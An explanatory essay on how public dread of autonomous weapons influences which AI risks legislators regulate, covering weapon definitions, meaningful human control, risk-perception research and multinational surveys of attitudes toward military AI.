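# How public dread of autonomous weapons shapes which AI risks get regulated

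## What autonomous weapons are and what the claim about dread says

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and headline writers call such weapons "killer robots", and they are among the most vivid fears people have about artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats have discussed limits on them for well over a decade. Over the same period, AI has spread into offices, schools and police stations, and legislatures have had to choose which of its dangers to address first. One claim is that public dread drives this choice, so lawmakers start with the danger that frightens people most, even where others may do more harm. A rival view is that a vivid fear helps, because people who worry about killer robots come to want rules for AI in general.

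### Which weapons count

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. In a later edition of the paper, the ICRC (2026) stressed that the user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

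This mechanism doesn't require AI. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, along with the rapid-fire guns that defend against incoming missiles and some "loitering munitions", drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits too, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online national security law journal Just Security. A newer example is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts the radio link.

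Whether autonomous weapons already exist in significant numbers depends on how broadly they are defined. The ICRC, which uses a broader definition, says they are already used in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, treats them as a special class of weapons that are not yet in widespread development. Mines aside, armed forces mostly use the weapons in the ICRC's category against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and nearly always with a supervising operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees this changing as armed forces widen the range of targets and develop more offensive systems. Still, machines that hunt people, as the term "killer robot" suggests, are so far the exception.

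A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person flies it and picks the target. Operators largely piloted the early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only in the final dive. Software that only suggests targets is also different. It sorts through images and other intelligence and proposes what to strike, and a person decides. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) recounts that the United States reportedly used AI in this way to select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. Reports of civilian deaths followed. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such tools, so a ban on those weapons would not by itself apply to them.

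In practice, the line between autonomous and human-controlled weapons can be unclear. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and pick out targets by computer vision after losing the radio signal. The autonomy of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, is more disputed. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a comment by a British disarmament group, quotes a report on the war in Libya that credited the weapons there with a "fire, forget and find" capability. The manufacturer says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's strikes in full. Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than it is technically capable of. The American firm Anduril built its Altius drones to run a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said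 in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

Official definitions have nonetheless become similar. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In Geneva, countries negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The draft by their expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), similarly covers systems able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. According to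 the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told member states in September 2026 that the group had adopted a characterisation by consensus. How to apply these definitions to particular cases remains unsettled. Just Security's article imagines a commander who sends a swarm of drones against one formation of tanks, which scatters before they arrive. The Pentagon's rules do not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the separate tanks, or whether they would still be attacking a target that a person had chosen.

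### Meaningful human control

The best-known proposal for limiting these weapons is to require "meaningful human control" over each use of force. An officer who approves a target every few seconds because the system recommends it has control in name only. Jungherr and his co-authors say meaningful control requires a person to understand how the system is behaving, watch it as it operates, be able to intervene if it fails, and be answerable for what it does. Each of these becomes harder as the machine does more, partly because people who monitor automated systems tend to lose track of the situation and trust the machine too readily.

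In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva, the campaign Stop Killer Robots mainly argues that nobody can truly be held accountable for an attack that nobody controlled. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at the design or planning stage cannot replace control during use on the battlefield. It adds that armed forces may have to run such weapons at human speed, which would reduce their military appeal. The 2025 draft from Geneva sets limits that an engineer or commander could check. Under it, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

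Governments read these phrases very differently. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. This is much weaker than requiring a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often say US policy requires a human in the loop, though it does not. Turkey has said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the Geneva wording on control creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control. Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A text that promises human control may therefore require a government to change its practices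 a great deal or hardly at all.

### The risks that compete for rules

Autonomous weapons are one of many AI risks. Job loss is a risk because AI may do work that people now earn a living from. Discrimination arises when systems that screen job applicants, borrowers or suspects reproduce the bias in the records they learned from. Deepfakes are fabricated images, recordings and videos of real people. Harm to children includes sexual imagery and chatbots that give young users dangerous advice or make them emotionally dependent. Surveillance means tracking people on a large scale, for example by face recognition. Criminal misuse ranges from automated fraud to help with cyberattacks. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their near successors, through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

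Several of these risks have victims who can testify before a committee today. Catastrophic risk has none yet, which puts it at a disadvantage in competing for legislators' time. But catastrophic risk and autonomous weapons both involve the idea of a machine escaping human control, so fear could spread most easily between these two, and people could most easily confuse them. Risks within military AI also compete for attention. Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and image analysis to cyber operations and targeting, and Jungherr and his co-authors call fully autonomous lethal systems "only an edge case" of it. A government that thought only about killer robots could overlook the software that armies already use to suggest targets.

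### The claim as four questions

The idea that dread of autonomous weapons shapes AI regulation combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for all. Four questions separate them:

1. Do people dread autonomous weapons?
2. Does that dread win attention from policymakers?
3. Does the attention produce binding rules?
4. Does the attention take anything from other AI risks, or add anything to them?

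In risk research, dread is the degree to which people feel a hazard to be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate many hazards on many qualities, a method called the psychometric paradigm. If people rated autonomous weapons high on these qualities, and higher than deepfakes or job loss, that would show that they dread the weapons more than those other AI risks. If the ratings were ordinary, or if people voiced alarm only when a pollster raised the subject, the claim that dread shapes regulation would be doubtful from the start. Low support for the weapons does not prove dread, since a person can reject a weapon as dishonourable or useless without fearing it. Jungherr and his co-authors surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least accepted of six military uses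 of AI in every country. This is good evidence of unease, but it does not show how that unease compares with worry about AI outside the armed forces.

Researchers can measure political attention by counting hearings, bills, speeches and summit agenda items. The claim gains support if these increase after public fear rises, or if governments with more fearful citizens take up the subject earlier. Evidence that attention follows something else regardless of public feeling, such as new weapons on the battlefield or the work of a few persistent diplomats, would weaken it. These explanations are hard to separate because a new weapon can alarm the public and diplomats at the same time.

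A binding rule is a treaty or law that obliges those it covers, unlike a declaration, guideline or voluntary commitment. A treaty or statute limiting autonomous weapons would support the claim about dread if the record showed that public fear was among the reasons for it. Years of attention that end in more talks count against the claim. For example, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Geneva meeting of November 2026 closed without a mandate for a treaty and with discussions due to run until 2028. Some measures are harder to classify. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy binds the department's own staff, but the executive can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and a memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 told the Pentagon to review it within 90 days. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports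 a step towards binding rules, though a committee's approval does not make them law.

Dread of autonomous weapons could weaken regulation of other AI risks, strengthen it, or have no effect. Crowding out means that attention to one risk reduces attention to another, or reduces the rules for it. If this happened, there would be fewer hearings and bills on, say, discrimination whenever autonomous weapons dominated the agenda, with no matching fall in discrimination itself. Spillover means that attention to one risk increases attention to another, or leads to more rules for it. Signs of it would include legislators extending the idea of human control from weapons to hiring software, or voters wanting limits on advanced AI because they were alarmed about weapons. There may be no effect because arms diplomats and the officials who oversee lenders or schools seldom work on the same agenda. In the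 nine-country survey, people who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept fully autonomous lethal force, but their objection was not broadly associated with their views on military AI as a whole. The moral objection seems narrow, which is slight evidence against spillover in public opinion.

Attention to autonomous weapons can crowd out other AI risks even if no rule on weapons ever emerges, because policymakers can spend years on a subject without producing anything binding. For people who worry about those other risks, losing that time and getting no weapons rule is the worst combination.

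### Why landmines and nuclear power come up

Autonomous weapons are usually compared to two older technologies because public fear and strict rules went together in both cases. Landmines are the closer comparison. The ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, since the victim sets them off, and traces the treaties that restrict or prohibit them to the suffering they caused. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same phrase the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines uses to define a mine. A large difference is that mines had maimed people for decades before governments banned them, while the campaign against autonomous weapons asks for a ban before most of the harm has happened.

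Nuclear power is a civilian technology that people feared and governments regulated heavily, though most countries did not forbid it. Like advanced AI, it offers large benefits along with the possibility of a rare disaster. Coal smoke kills many people but causes far less alarm, which raises the question of whether governments set the strictest rules for the most dangerous technology or the most dreaded one.

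### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys that repeat the same questions over several years can show how much people fear autonomous weapons compared with other AI risks, and whether that changes. They cannot show that this fear influenced any lawmaker. The answers also depend on wording, and the same gun can be called a "killer robot" or an "automated defence system".

Researchers use experiments to test cause and effect. They randomly assign people to read different texts, such as a story about a drone attack or a neutral text, and compare their answers afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the text. But researchers are measuring the effect on individuals, usually within minutes, and a legislature with a crowded calendar and pressure from lobbyists may behave quite differently.

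Historical comparison can follow a whole case from public alarm to a working law, but it is prone to selection bias. Writers choose landmines and nuclear power because people feared them and governments regulated them, and seldom include hazards that people dreaded but legislators ignored. Policy records (treaty drafts, statutes, votes and transcripts) show what governments did, in what order, and whether the result is binding. They are less reliable evidence of motive. A delegation that raises legal objections to a treaty may be protecting a weapons programme, and a statute's sponsors may have left out catastrophic AI risk because they lacked the votes, doubted the evidence or were thinking about something else.

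## Theories of how dread draws regulation

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr studied accident records to work out how safe a technology has to be before a society will accept it. He assumed that trial and error had already brought each activity to a tolerable balance of risk and benefit. He concluded that, for equal benefits, people tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards they do not choose, such as food preservatives. As the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubts about his assumptions led researchers to ask people directly about risk. Their method became the psychometric paradigm, and the idea that dread draws regulation comes largely from it.

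### How researchers measure dread

Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues published the founding study in 1978. Their participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and the members' husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

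Participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged the benefit of each to society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. They then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and if it was too high, how many times safer the item should become. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk calls for "serious action, such as legislation", so these answers come close to measuring how much regulation people want.

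Participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much personal skill can protect against it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people think about it calmly or with gut dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

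Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that seem involuntary also tend to seem uncontrollable, for example. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying scores that reproduce the pattern almost as well. The researcher first averages the participants' ratings and standardises each scale, so that a typical hazard scores zero. With two factors, the model is then:

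rating of hazard *h* on scale *s* ≈ *a*(*s*) × unknown(*h*) + *b*(*s*) × dread(*h*)

The two scores for hazard *h* give its position on a map. The weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, show how closely a scale follows each factor. In the 2013 data, the control scale had loadings of −0.34 and −0.88. Their squares add up to about 0.89, so the two factors account for roughly nine-tenths of the differences in how controllable the hazards seem. Over all nine scales, two factors accounted for 84 per cent of the differences between hazards, and a third would have added only 6 percentage points.

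Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which scales have the largest loadings. In 2013, one factor, "unknown risk", grouped hazards that were new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The other, "dread", grouped gut dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88, ignoring the sign), mass deaths (0.85), fatality (0.67) and involuntary exposure (0.65). Dread in this sense is a set of judgments about a hazard, so someone can score a hazard high on it without feeling afraid at the time. The set has changed since 1978, when the second factor consisted mostly of fatality and control belonged to the first. The version now in general use took shape in later work by the same group, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987).

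Nuclear power shows how far lay people and experts can differ. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the same researchers, compared how three lay groups and a group of experts ranked the 30 items. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, members of a business and service club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while lay scores followed it only loosely. Ignorance of the death counts explains little of this difference, because lay people's estimates were roughly realistic. They were thinking about a disastrous year, in which almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, excluding later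 cancers, and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any one year.

The gap between the public and specialists may be narrower for AI than for other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, although specialists who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues.

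### From dread to a demand for rules

Early studies consistently found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Unknown risk mattered less to these judgements. Slovic and colleagues suspected that it mattered more after an accident, because a mishap with a poorly understood technology is a warning of trouble to come. They pointed to the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time but shook the whole industry.

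The 2013 replication showed a weaker link between how risky people thought an activity was and how much safer they wanted it to become. The correlations were 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups in 1978, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found 0.25 and 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with 30 items. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk, which suggests that people can regard something as deadly and be content with the existing rules. They ranked nuclear power second and wanted it about two and a half times safer. Dread still went with higher perceived risk, but it did not significantly predict how much risk people would accept. The sample was small and differed from the original one, so the change may not reflect a real shift in American opinion.

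Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued around 2000 that the model explains only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individual people think a hazard is. The much higher figures in the literature come from averages. In 2013, the two factors accounted for about 60 per cent of the differences in average perceived risk. Averaging can produce such a gap almost by itself. If a fifth of the variation in single ratings comes from views everyone shares and the rest from personal differences, averaging over 75 people divides the personal part by 75, from 0.80 to about 0.01, and leaves the shared part at 0.20. A model that captured only the shared views would then explain 95 per cent of the variation in the averages but 20 per cent of the variation in individual answers. Sjöberg also suspected that people may dread a hazard because they already judge it risky, in which case dread can't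 explain the judgment.

The usual reply is that averages are the right quantity for some purposes. A government deciding which hazards to regulate deals with the public as a whole, and the average rankings are stable. The 1978 and 2013 risk rankings correlated at 0.83 even though they came from different samples. But averages don't show which citizens will write to a legislator or change their vote. Sjöberg's lower figure is the relevant one for that question. Even Slovic and his co-authors concluded that no single map of hazards fits everyone. One study they cite sorted people into four types, including some who focused on benefits and others who focused on risks.

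### Where autonomous weapons would fall

No published study seems to have rated autonomous weapons on the nine scales. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), Germans rated 71 AI scenarios, some about warfare, on risk and benefit but not on the scales behind dread and unknown risk. The last column of the table below is therefore an illustrative guess at how a civilian in a war zone might rate an autonomous weapon that hunts people. It appears beside the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber measured for two other hazards.

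| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Handguns (measured) | Nuclear power (measured) | Autonomous weapons (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 2.8 | 5.1 | High |
| Immediate to delayed | 1.8 | 4.4 | Low |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 1.8 | 3.6 | High |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.0 | 2.5 | Middling |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 4.9 | 2.2 | Low |
| New to old | 5.7 | 3.7 | Low |
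| Kills singly to kills many at once | 4.0 | 6.0 | Middling to high |
| Common to dreaded | 4.4 | 5.3 | High |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.5 | 5.7 | High |

On these guesses, the weapon scores high on dread, near nuclear power, and fairly high on unknown risk, though its immediate effect lowers the second score. The scores depend heavily on how the weapon is described. A landmine is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but it would score much lower on unknown risk because it is old and people understand exactly what it does. The scores also depend on the rater. A voter far from any battlefield might find the same weapon dreadful but feel no personal danger from it.

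High scores for dread and unknown risk may not be enough to predict how dangerous people consider a technology. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had 300 Italian workers rate seven digital hazards on much the same scales. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was the only one that scored high on both dread and unknown risk, yet the workers rated it among the least risky of the seven, well below identity theft and malware. The comparison with autonomous weapons is loose, because these ratings concern office tools and a weapon is meant to kill.

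People may also sort hazards in ways that the nine scales miss. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the risk scales were quite different from theirs. People might likewise group autonomous weapons with other forms of violence rather than with other AI risks.

### Why vivid dangers outweigh likely ones

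The psychometric studies describe which hazards people fear but explain less about why a fear grows or spreads. Part of the explanation is availability, a mental shortcut that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the 2013 ratings, private aviation and handguns had both moved about two points towards the "kills many at once" end of the scale since 1978. Weeks before the survey, an airliner had crashed in San Francisco and a gunman had killed several people in Florida. Fox-Glassman and Weber think these events contributed to the change but did not test this. People have few real examples of autonomous weapons to remember, but films about murderous machines have given them plenty of fictional ones.

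In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein added a second mechanism. He argues that when a danger stirs strong emotion, people focus on the bad outcome and give little thought to how likely it is. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, discusses an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that shows the effect. Participants said what they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of 20 dollars. The typical offer to avoid losing the money rose from 1 dollar when the chance was 1 per cent to 18 dollars when it was 99 per cent. For the shock, it rose only from 7 dollars to 10 dollars. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a similar result for arsenic in drinking water. People given a vivid description of the resulting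 cancer offered about the same amount to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments under public pressure neglect probabilities just as individuals do. The experiments do not show this directly, because they tested individuals, who had no advisers or budget to consult. The argument is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm they will do. Without one, a critic cannot tell whether the public is ignoring the odds or making a reasonable guess about them. Sunstein notes that people also sometimes neglect probability by treating a real risk as if it did not exist. This could easily happen with catastrophic AI risk, because there is no past disaster to bring it to mind. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein counts vivid examples as a remedy, because reminders of what went wrong lead people to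 protect themselves.

Fear can also spread because people express it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines two social processes to explain this. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger take other people's alarm as evidence, and the alarm becomes more convincing as more people express it. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet or join in to avoid looking callous or foolish. Activists, journalists and politicians can set off both kinds of cascade by publicising a striking example.

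One of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump that began to leak in the 1970s. Residents, led by Lois Gibbs, organised and drew national coverage. The government eventually paid to move hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up toxic sites. Researchers who later followed former residents reported somewhat more premature births and birth defects than expected among their children. Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020), an opinion essay, therefore oversimplifies when it retells the case as a false alarm in which officials measured the chemicals and found too little to harm anyone. Whether or not the local fear was in proportion to the danger, it led to a binding national law within a few years.

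Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can do good. To limit the harm, they propose insulating civil servants from mass demands and giving the public an accessible scientific database on risks. The campaign against killer robots has some features of a cascade, including a memorable name and an appeal that politicians may find politically risky to dismiss. To show that the campaign is a cascade, researchers would need evidence that people or governments express more concern in public than they have in private.

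### Whether the fear is a mistake

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) disputes the assumption behind insulating officials from public fear, which is that the fear is mostly an error. According to its theory of cultural cognition, people judge an activity's danger partly by whether it fits their idea of a good society. Someone who values authority and self-reliance tends to find guns less threatening than someone who values equality and collective care, and both then accept the evidence that suits them. On this view, disputes about risk are often disputes about values, which expert cost-benefit analysis hides but does not settle. Kahan and his co-authors grant that hiding the values might spare the law some bitter conflicts. Sunstein replied that culture matters largely because it determines which examples people find memorable and whom they believe, so cultural cognition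 works through the same mental shortcuts.

If cultural cognition is right, an average level of dread about autonomous weapons can hide two camps, one that sees a drone swarm as a menace and another that sees it as protection. There is a hint of this in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues. People who saw more risk in AI were, on the whole, more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they wanted their own side to have such a powerful technology before an adversary did. A legislature that hears from both camps may do nothing, even if its citizens are on average quite frightened.

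Slovic defends lay judgment on different grounds. He accepts that the public is sometimes misinformed but argues that lay people use a richer idea of risk than experts do. Beyond annual deaths, they consider whether people consented to the danger, whether it falls on them fairly, whether it threatens future generations and whether it could kill thousands at once. Someone can reasonably object more to 100 deaths from a machine nobody controls than to 100 deaths from mountain climbing. The objection that nobody can be held responsible for a machine's attack rests on a value of this kind, so a low death toll would not refute it.

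This defence works better for some parts of the dread factor than for others. Consent and accountability are plausible values, but paying the same to remove a small risk as to remove one ten times larger is harder to defend on any values, unless people care about being free of the risk altogether. Researchers could distinguish mistakes about probability from moral objections by telling people more about the odds and seeing whether their dread falls. It should fall if it reflects a mistake, but hardly move if it reflects a moral objection.

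### How a fear reaches the agenda

A government can follow public fear even when its own experts rank the dangers differently. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had experts compare 31 environmental problems. As Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions*, the experts ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals highest, while polls of the time showed that the public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. The EPA's report concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates. This is among the better evidence that public concern affects what regulators do, though the EPA could only spend according to laws that Congress had written, some of them after scares such as Love Canal.

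A danger that people fear still has to get rule-makers' attention. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why risks that experts consider minor sometimes have large effects on society. They proposed that a hazard's impact depends on how psychological, social and cultural processes amplify or dampen the signals about it. News coverage and campaign groups can do either. The framework is so general that it is easy to apply after an event but hard to use for predictions.

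The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a more specific account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A legislature can't consider every issue at once, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists, such as a committee, an agency and the industry they oversee. These groups change policy slowly because their members broadly agree on what the issue is about. Occasionally outsiders change how people describe the issue, for example from economic progress to public danger, and a new committee or court takes it up. More press coverage attracts more politicians, who generate more coverage, and the rules may change abruptly after decades of stability. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. They later found signs of it in US budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and fewer are moderate than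 a steady process would produce.

On this account, the same amount of public dread can have no effect in one year and a large effect in another. Much depends on where officials handle the issue. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any government can block a change there, even when attention rises.

A disaster often starts the shift. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or could do greater harm later, mostly in one place or to one group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and proposals already existed. The spill made further delay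 embarrassing, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland found that events have less effect where no organised group is ready with a proposal.

Autonomous weapons have organised advocates and draft texts, but no event that fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The best-known candidate, the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya, became public through a UN report about a year after the fighting, and whether the drones acted autonomously is still disputed. Even after a massacre, investigators might struggle to prove that no operator had chosen the targets. Of the risks in advanced AI, a large cyberattack could come closer to a focusing event, because everyone would see the damage within hours, even if its cause were unclear.

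### Three predictions for AI

*Crowding out* follows from limited attention. If a legislature can give serious time to only a few AI questions, time spent on autonomous weapons leaves less for the others. The psychologist Elke Weber has suggested that individuals have a similar limit, a "finite pool of worry" that one concern can use up. The effect should be strongest where the same people handle both weapons and other AI risks, such as a small technology committee or one minister's staff. Weapons should also compete most with catastrophic AI risk, because the two fields share specialists. In an early test of whether AI risks compete for ordinary people's concern, warnings of an AI apocalypse did not reduce concern about present harms, the University of Zurich reported.

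In *spillover*, dread of one technology extends to similar ones. If people dread autonomous weapons because the machines seem uncontrollable and their users unaccountable, they should feel some of the same dread towards other AI with those qualities. Politicians could then present AI in general as a problem of human control, the kind of change in an issue's image that Baumgartner and Jones describe.

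People who worry about one hazard tend to worry about others. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their views of AI. Groups that worried more about AI also thought local driving hazards, including speeding and drunk driving, were more severe. Drunk driving has little in common with AI, so the result may mean only that some people are more anxious in general or share a worldview. It does not show that fear of AI made anyone more concerned about driving hazards.

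Whether fear spreads from one hazard to another may depend on how people classify them. Johnson and Tversky observed that after someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, people became afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but apparently not of foods, which were as easy to tamper with. If people classify killer robots as AI, an atrocity committed with them could bring rules for chatbots and advanced models. If people classify the robots as weapons, the rules would cover drones and missiles and have little effect on AI companies.

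*Symbolic action* means that governments respond to dread with statements, principles and meetings, without restricting the weapons. The American political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a large, loosely organised public often settles for reassurance, while small organised groups obtain the concrete benefits. Dread of autonomous weapons is widespread, but few voters follow arms control closely, while armed forces and manufacturers follow it constantly. Probability neglect makes the public easier to reassure. If people respond to the image of a killer robot and pay little attention to the size of the risk, a declaration that humans will remain in control may calm them as well as a treaty would. Officials also gain credit for acting, even if the danger does not fall.

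If public dread leads mainly to symbolic action, there would be many declarations and few binding rules, and those rules would mainly prohibit weapons no army plans to build. Slow but genuine progress could produce the same record, since governments sometimes agree on principles years before they accept obligations. After the first agreements, however, genuine progress should bring narrower definitions, ways to check compliance and some states giving up weapons they wanted, whereas symbolic action should bring more general statements each time the public becomes alarmed.

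## Surveys: how people rank autonomous weapons among AI risks

When pollsters ask only about autonomous weapons, most respondents object to them. When researchers compare military uses of AI with other uses, war is among the most feared, at about the same level as crime and surveillance. The main findings of the American polls on AI in the autumn of 2026 were about jobs, the speed of development and the loss of human control, with very little about weapons.

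### Early polls on killer robots

The political scientist Charli Carpenter ran one of the first polls on autonomous weapons in 2013, the year that a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched its campaign against killer robots. She found that 55 per cent of 1,000 American adults opposed fully autonomous weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the campaign, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of such weapons in war, 22 per cent supported it and the rest were unsure. When Ipsos repeated the poll two years later in 28 countries, 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour.

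In 2018 Ipsos also gave opponents a list of reasons to choose from. Two-thirds chose the statement that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half chose the lack of accountability. Both are objections of principle rather than fear. But the moral language was Ipsos's, and respondents might have put their objections differently in their own words.

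These polls gave campaigners a majority to cite in Geneva, one that was stable over the two years. But they do not compare autonomous weapons with other uses of AI. Someone who opposed autonomous weapons in 2018 may have opposed face recognition more strongly, or may never have thought about either before the interview.

### Six military uses in nine countries

The 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues compares attitudes toward six military uses of AI. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users online in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) between late January and early March. Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involve killing and three do not. In each set, the AI supplies information in one use, recommends an action to a person in another,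 and acts by itself in the third. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

| Use of AI | Lethal? | What the AI does | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Informs | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Suggesting safe evacuation routes | No | Recommends | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Steering drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
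| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | Informs | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Recommends | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
| Finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

In every country, people accepted non-lethal uses more readily than lethal ones. Removing the human made little difference when the use was non-lethal. British support fell by 0.23 points between the evacuation routes and the drones that disrupt communications, but by 0.56 points between suggesting an attack and carrying one out. Germans reacted similarly, while in Taiwan support fell by only 0.22 points between suggesting an attack and carrying one out.

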